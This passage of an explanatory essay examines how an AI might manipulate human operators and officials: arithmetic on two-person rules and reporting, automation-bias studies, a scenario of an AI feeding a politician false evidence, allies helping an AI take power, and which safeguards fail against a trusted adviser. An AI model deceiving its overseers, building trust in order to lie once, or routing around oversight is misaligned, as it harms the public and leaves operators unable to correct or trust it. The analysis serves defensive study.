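The result depends heavily on what else is true:

| Situation | Chance of at least one success in 200 approaches |
|---|---|
| Each operator can act alone | 87% |
| Two operators must agree, and decide independently | 2% |
| Two must agree, and the second does so half the time once the first has | 63% |
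| Each can act alone, but half of all refusals lead to a report, and the first report ends the campaign | 2% |

If two people must both agree, and each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that both agree is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. An AI that approached 200 such pairs would still have about a 98% chance of failing with all of them. This arithmetic is why the two-person rule is so attractive to people who design dangerous systems.

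Colleagues in a control room are rarely independent. They see the same screens, and the second person may sign because the first already has. If the second person signs half the time after the first has signed, the chance that both sign rises from one in 10,000 to one in 200, and most of the protection is lost. That rate is plausible, since half of the hospital teams in the resuscitation experiment followed a dangerous order together. The two-person rule works best if the second person checks the facts through another channel before learning what the first decided.

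**Reports.** The earlier formula for recruiting insiders applies here too. About half of the 99 refusals in every 100 approaches lead to a report, so the chance of a success before the first report is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.495) ≈ 2%.

The campaign ends after about two approaches on average, so the AI never makes most of the 200. But if only one refusal in 100 led to a report, the chance of success would rise back to 49%. An organisation could get a lot of protection by making suspicious requests easy to report and by acting on the first report.

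The 87% also assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently. That is reasonable if one operator in 100 is vulnerable and the AI doesn't know which. But the 1% could instead be the chance that the AI's argument works on every operator, with a 99% chance that it works on none. The chance of success would then be 1% whether the AI made one approach or 200. A two-person rule wouldn't lower it, because an argument that worked on every operator would work on both. The truth is probably in between, because people differ but also have a lot in common.

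An attacker may also run short of targets. One who will accept damage anywhere can try operators all over the world, but one who needs a particular control room may find only 20 people there. Making 20 approaches instead of 200 lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 18%. Even with 200 approaches, the chance that at least one leads to harm is also 18% if automatic protections or quick repairs defeat nine out of ten successful approaches. The reply that an attacker needs only one success is therefore strongest when any target will do and any success leads to serious harm.

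Nobody knows whether one in 100 is close to the real rate. It may be too low if the AI tricks operators into thinking the act is safe, and it may be far too high if they know they would be blacking out a hospital. At a rate of one in 10,000, the AI's chance of success with lone operators would be only 2%.

### Asking or breaking in

An AI that could break into a network might not need to persuade anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Breaking in also avoids the risk, shown by the reporting figures, that a target will report the attempt. Someone whom an AI has tried to recruit knows about it straight away, whereas the intruders in Ukraine went unnoticed for more than six months.

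A company network is easier to reach than the equipment that runs a grid or a reactor, at least where engineers have followed official advice. CISA recommends isolating control systems from the internet. Where outsiders need to monitor a system, it recommends a "data diode", a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. An AI outside the diode could monitor the grid but could not send it commands, so it would have to get a person to send them.

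Good network security could make persuasion more important by leaving people as the only way in. Hacking and persuasion also make each other easier. An intruder who has read a company's emails knows which supervisor to imitate, and an employee who falls for the imitation can connect a laptop to an isolated network. An AI could cause a blackout by combining a small deception with a break-in, even though doubters may well be right that no AI will argue an operator into causing one.

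CISA also advises companies to prepare for a control system that is working against safe operation. The agency had hackers in mind, but the advice would also apply to a company that had handed much of its switching to an AI it could no longer trust. Companies would need staff who can run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies' staff could. The specialists at the nuclear workshop warned that people lose such skills as they rely more on machines.

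## Trust built over time instead of one conversation

An operator who has followed an AI's recommendations twenty times a shift for two years will probably follow the next one too, perhaps without reading the reasons. An AI could get a protective device disabled by including that step among the routine ones in a maintenance plan, without arguing for it.

The possibility that an AI earns trust over time is the best reply to people who doubt that it could talk anyone into sabotage. Trained, loyal staff are hard to corrupt, but staff who trust an AI's advice may act on it and do harm without needing to be persuaded. Their managers may also decide to let the AI run the equipment.

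### An adviser that is usually right

The fullest version of the argument uses the earlier example of a politician who regards an AI as their smartest adviser. The AI wants the politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against them. It already has a long record of being right, often about surprising things. The politician once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

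The AI also controls much of what the politician sees, because it summarises documents and decides which messages come first. It helped bring about the think-tank report and the flood of letters from voters that seem to confirm the accusation. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI offers the weakest it can find. Checking everything independently would take time, so politicians who trusted their AIs would get ahead of those who didn't. The politician also has to stay alert every day, because the AI needs to succeed on only a few decisions.

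The AI doesn't need hypnotic powers, because the politician only has to believe something plausible, that a colleague is disloyal. But the argument assumes that the AI is hostile and outperforms people at every job done from a computer, and that nobody has taken precautions.

The cost of distrust is easy to see in a control room. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an operator gets 20 recommendations a shift, works 200 shifts a year and needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take

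20 × 200 × 5 = 20,000 minutes,

or about 333 hours a year, to find perhaps one bad recommendation. Few employers would pay for that. They would point to the AI's record instead, but a record can only rule out some dangers. After 1,000 sound recommendations in a row, the operator can be 95% confident that the AI makes random errors less than about 0.3% of the time. An AI that was waiting for the right moment to mislead them would have exactly the same record.

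Sceptics reply that governments already have advisers with their own agendas. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived this. The usual answer is that a biased human expert influences a few offices, while one AI could advise hundreds and also summarise the documents that a suspicious boss would use to check its advice. A rival company's AI might expose the deception, but only if it had separate information and no reason to cooperate with the first.

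False information from an AI has already passed through an institution without anyone intending it. In late 2025, British police helped justify a ban on an Israeli football club's supporters by citing an earlier match in Britain that an AI tool had made up. The error came out, and the local police chief lost his job over the affair. The case also shows that outsiders can catch such mistakes when the decision is public.

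### Willing helpers and people at the top

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI only slightly more persuasive than humans could help a human ally take control of a state, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon did so with human abilities. This argument depends more on choosing the right people than on trusted advice. The AI wouldn't need to pick the right ally at the start, because it could support many ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress.

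The essay argues that an AI could easily find human helpers, because some users already damage their own lives under a chatbot's influence, but that the AI's best targets are the heads of AI companies. These executives tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone, they are biased towards what they helped create. Their companies' models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. An AI would therefore gain far more by winning over one of them than by winning over a grid operator.

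One reader objected that superhuman persuasion might come late, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for far longer than mathematical ability. The contest with expert debaters weakens this objection for written arguments, but not for the methods of a cult leader like Charles Manson, who, as another reader pointed out, used drugs and power games as well as words. A third reader asked what an AI could do with power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation running. Someone replied that it would convince everyone AI was safe, get the necessary robots built, and then take over.

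The historical examples also leave out the many would-be dictators who failed. The essay accepts that most fail and relies on the AI trying many allies at once, but each one who fails might reveal what the AI asked for. That risk is much smaller with a chief executive, because the AI could propose things the executive already wanted, such as wider use of the company's own models.

One reader imagined a milder version, in which several talented people become attached to a likeable AI and start helping it without being asked. The reader doubted that the AI would attract the most useful people, because engineers and security experts seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached.

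### Users who campaigned for a chatbot

The best-documented attachment is to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used in several of the persuasion experiments. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026 and did not restore it.

Eight months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, supporters were still campaigning for its return, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Many supporters used a Reddit question session with Sam Altman to ask for the model back. One long-standing campaigner published a proposal for OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. The proposal did not ask for the training data or methods. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for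 GPT-5.6* that users protested again in November when OpenAI announced that model's retirement, which some called "painful".

These users tried to stop a company from switching off an AI, and in August 2025 they succeeded for a while. That is a small-scale version of what Hinton fears. But there's no public evidence that GPT-4o set out to recruit them, and they often had the same reasons as any customer who prefers an old product to its replacement.

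They are also very different from operators. They had no control over OpenAI's computers and had to ask the company openly for what they wanted. Posting a message broke no rule and endangered nobody. Releasing the weights secretly would have required an employee with access, and the campaign offers no evidence that it persuaded any such employee. The campaign is better evidence that an AI could gain political support than that it could get an employee to help it secretly.

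### How often professionals accept wrong advice

The argument about trusted advisers is easier to test, because researchers have spent decades studying *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments in written cases based on real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its help and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction.

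For about half of the clinicians, the AI replaced its wrong predictions with a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message became more likely to leave a sick patient untreated, as if they took the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. An AI trying to get an operator to overlook a fault might therefore have some success just by declining to comment.

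The loss was similar in the earlier trial of physicians who had taken an AI course. Those whose AI advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, consulting the AI was voluntary, and the physicians could also use conventional sources.

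Both experiments were short, but the worry is about trust that builds up over time. A good record seems to make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In the mammogram study described earlier, the supposed AI gave correct suggestions for the first ten images to establish its credibility, then got 12 of the next 40 wrong (*Augmentation or erosion?*).

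A nuclear crisis simulation shows how quickly an AI adviser's track record can matter. In five scenarios, 113 participants, most without relevant expertise, decided whether to launch a first strike on North Korea. In the last, the early-warning data looked fairly harmless, but the AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

| What participants had seen of the AI | Share who launched |
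|---|---|
| Sound advice in all four earlier scenarios | 31.4% |
| One obvious mistake in the earlier scenarios | 9.1% |
| No AI at all | 8.8% |

Four good answers from the AI more than tripled the launch rate, and one visible failure removed the effect. The participants had less than two minutes per scenario and knew that nobody would die, so the percentages can't be applied to real officers. The contrast between the groups is more useful because it suggests that showing operators an AI's failures during training could protect them.

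Other research supports the sceptics. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on automation bias and found that the strongest evidence of bias often came from studies of paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Of the seven studies in which experts did their usual kind of work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

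Long experience may even remove the bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear infections and measured the bias with an index, where a value above 1 means the AI pulled people towards wrong diagnoses. The index was 1.4 for students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten, and 0.9 for those with eleven or more. In the hospital trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not. This is evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a dangerous assessment.

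Expertise sometimes helps less. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors in *AI Knows Best* (2025) made a wrong decision 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for online participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

These results broadly fit the earlier evidence that expertise helps most with familiar problems. But none of these studies followed professionals through years of working with an AI that was nearly always right. The eight-week stealth experiment lasted much longer than most, though it tested political opinions rather than advice that people depended on.

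### Pilots, missile crews and cadets

Members of the armed forces have died because crews trusted machines. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified the Tornado as an enemy missile. A Pentagon review found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. The crews believed they were defending themselves, so nobody had to persuade them to fire on an ally.

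Distrust can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement. A rule telling operators to ignore the computer whenever they feel unsure would therefore not solve the problem.

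Experience helped pilots when researchers fed them false GPS data in a flight simulator. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), novices often trusted the GPS despite visible inconsistencies. Experts were more cautious and more likely to radio for help, but they too sometimes looked for evidence that fitted their first, mistaken explanation.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its shape, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier images, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets also paid more attention than the public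 to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested.

Military training is a plausible explanation, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also students who had a few seconds per image and no history with the AI. Kahn and colleagues warn that careful individuals won't help if their superiors order them to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies.

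Speed adds to that pressure. The US military's Maven system, which helps identify targets, let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in Iraq. The smaller unit also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

### When reliance counts as persuasion

People in these experiments went along with errors that the AI tools made or that researchers planted in the tools' output. The tools weren't trying to persuade anyone, so the results measure how vulnerable people are to a trusted source, not how skilled an AI is at exploiting that trust.

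Researchers who study reliance tend to treat it separately from deception. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sorted AI incidents using instructions that included people who followed a system without checking it but excluded victims of voice-cloning scams. This separation works for today's accidents, but not for an AI that gives honest advice for two years and then lies once, because its target would be both relying on it and deceived by it.

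A recommendation that leads an operator to open a breaker is persuasion in the sense defined at the start, even if the operator barely thinks about it. It is also deception if the AI chose a false recommendation to get the breaker opened. If the AI opens breakers by itself and the operator only reads about it afterwards, the AI has not persuaded the operator, because no message changed the operator's decision. Any persuasion happened earlier, when somebody agreed to let the AI open breakers by itself.

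One critic of the politician scenario similarly argued that it is about the temptation to defer to a very competent AI, not persuasion. This distinction matters for testing because a developer could find a model unremarkable against champion debaters and learn almost nothing about whether people would follow it after a year of good advice.

### Handing over control by choice

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already raised the issue in an October lecture at Harvard. He said that much of the industry accepts such a future because people think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

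The argument for letting an AI decide resembles the one for self-driving cars. If an AI prevents more deaths than any human could, more people will die if we refuse to let it decide. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

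Mills (25 November 2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. Amodei said elsewhere that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

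Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, citing human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

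Amodei said on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it govern society, which he opposes, is different from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements support the original reading.

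All three executives say people should control society's future, so their stated positions are closer than their quarrel makes them seem. Their companies also all sell systems that do more and more work unaided. Running a power grid looks like a task, much as driving a car does. If a manager let an AI switch breakers without a human signature because it made fewer mistakes than the operators, nobody would think of this as a change of government. But the AI would have the control that the pessimists expect it to win by persuasion. If many managers made the same sensible-looking choice, an AI could come to run a great deal of machinery without deceiving anyone.

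### Two people with the same adviser

Several defences against a single manipulative conversation do little against an adviser people already trust:

| Safeguard | Against a stranger's request | Against a trusted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Second signature | Strong if the second person decides independently | Fails if both people rely on the same AI |
| Calling back on a known number | Exposes an impostor | No use, because the AI is not posing as anyone |
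| Background checks | Can screen out likely recruits | No use, because the operator is loyal |
| Reporting suspicious requests | Can end a campaign early | Weak, because the request looks routine |
| Limits on the length and speed of messages | Remove much of the AI's advantage | Weak, because operators want only a short recommendation |
| Automatic protection | Works whoever asks | Works unless the AI can change its settings |

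The second signature loses the most value as a safeguard. The earlier calculation for pairs considered the risk that the second person would copy the first. Here both could sign without copying each other, even if they disagreed about everything else, because both have read the same false summary. Adding a third or fourth person would not help if they had all read it too.

Having a second person check the facts separately still helps, but that person now needs to decide before seeing either the AI's recommendation or the first person's decision. A second AI could also help, as long as it came from another developer and could not read the first one's output. Two systems trained on similar data might still make the same mistake, and two hostile ones might cooperate.

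Random checks are cheaper than checking everything. If operators thoroughly checked one recommendation in 20, chosen so that the AI couldn't predict which, they would have only a 5% chance of catching a single false one. But if the AI's plan needed 20 false recommendations, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Spot checks are much better at stopping a long scheme than a single well-timed lie. To stop a single lie, the company would have to rely on equipment that blocks dangerous commands no matter who sends them.
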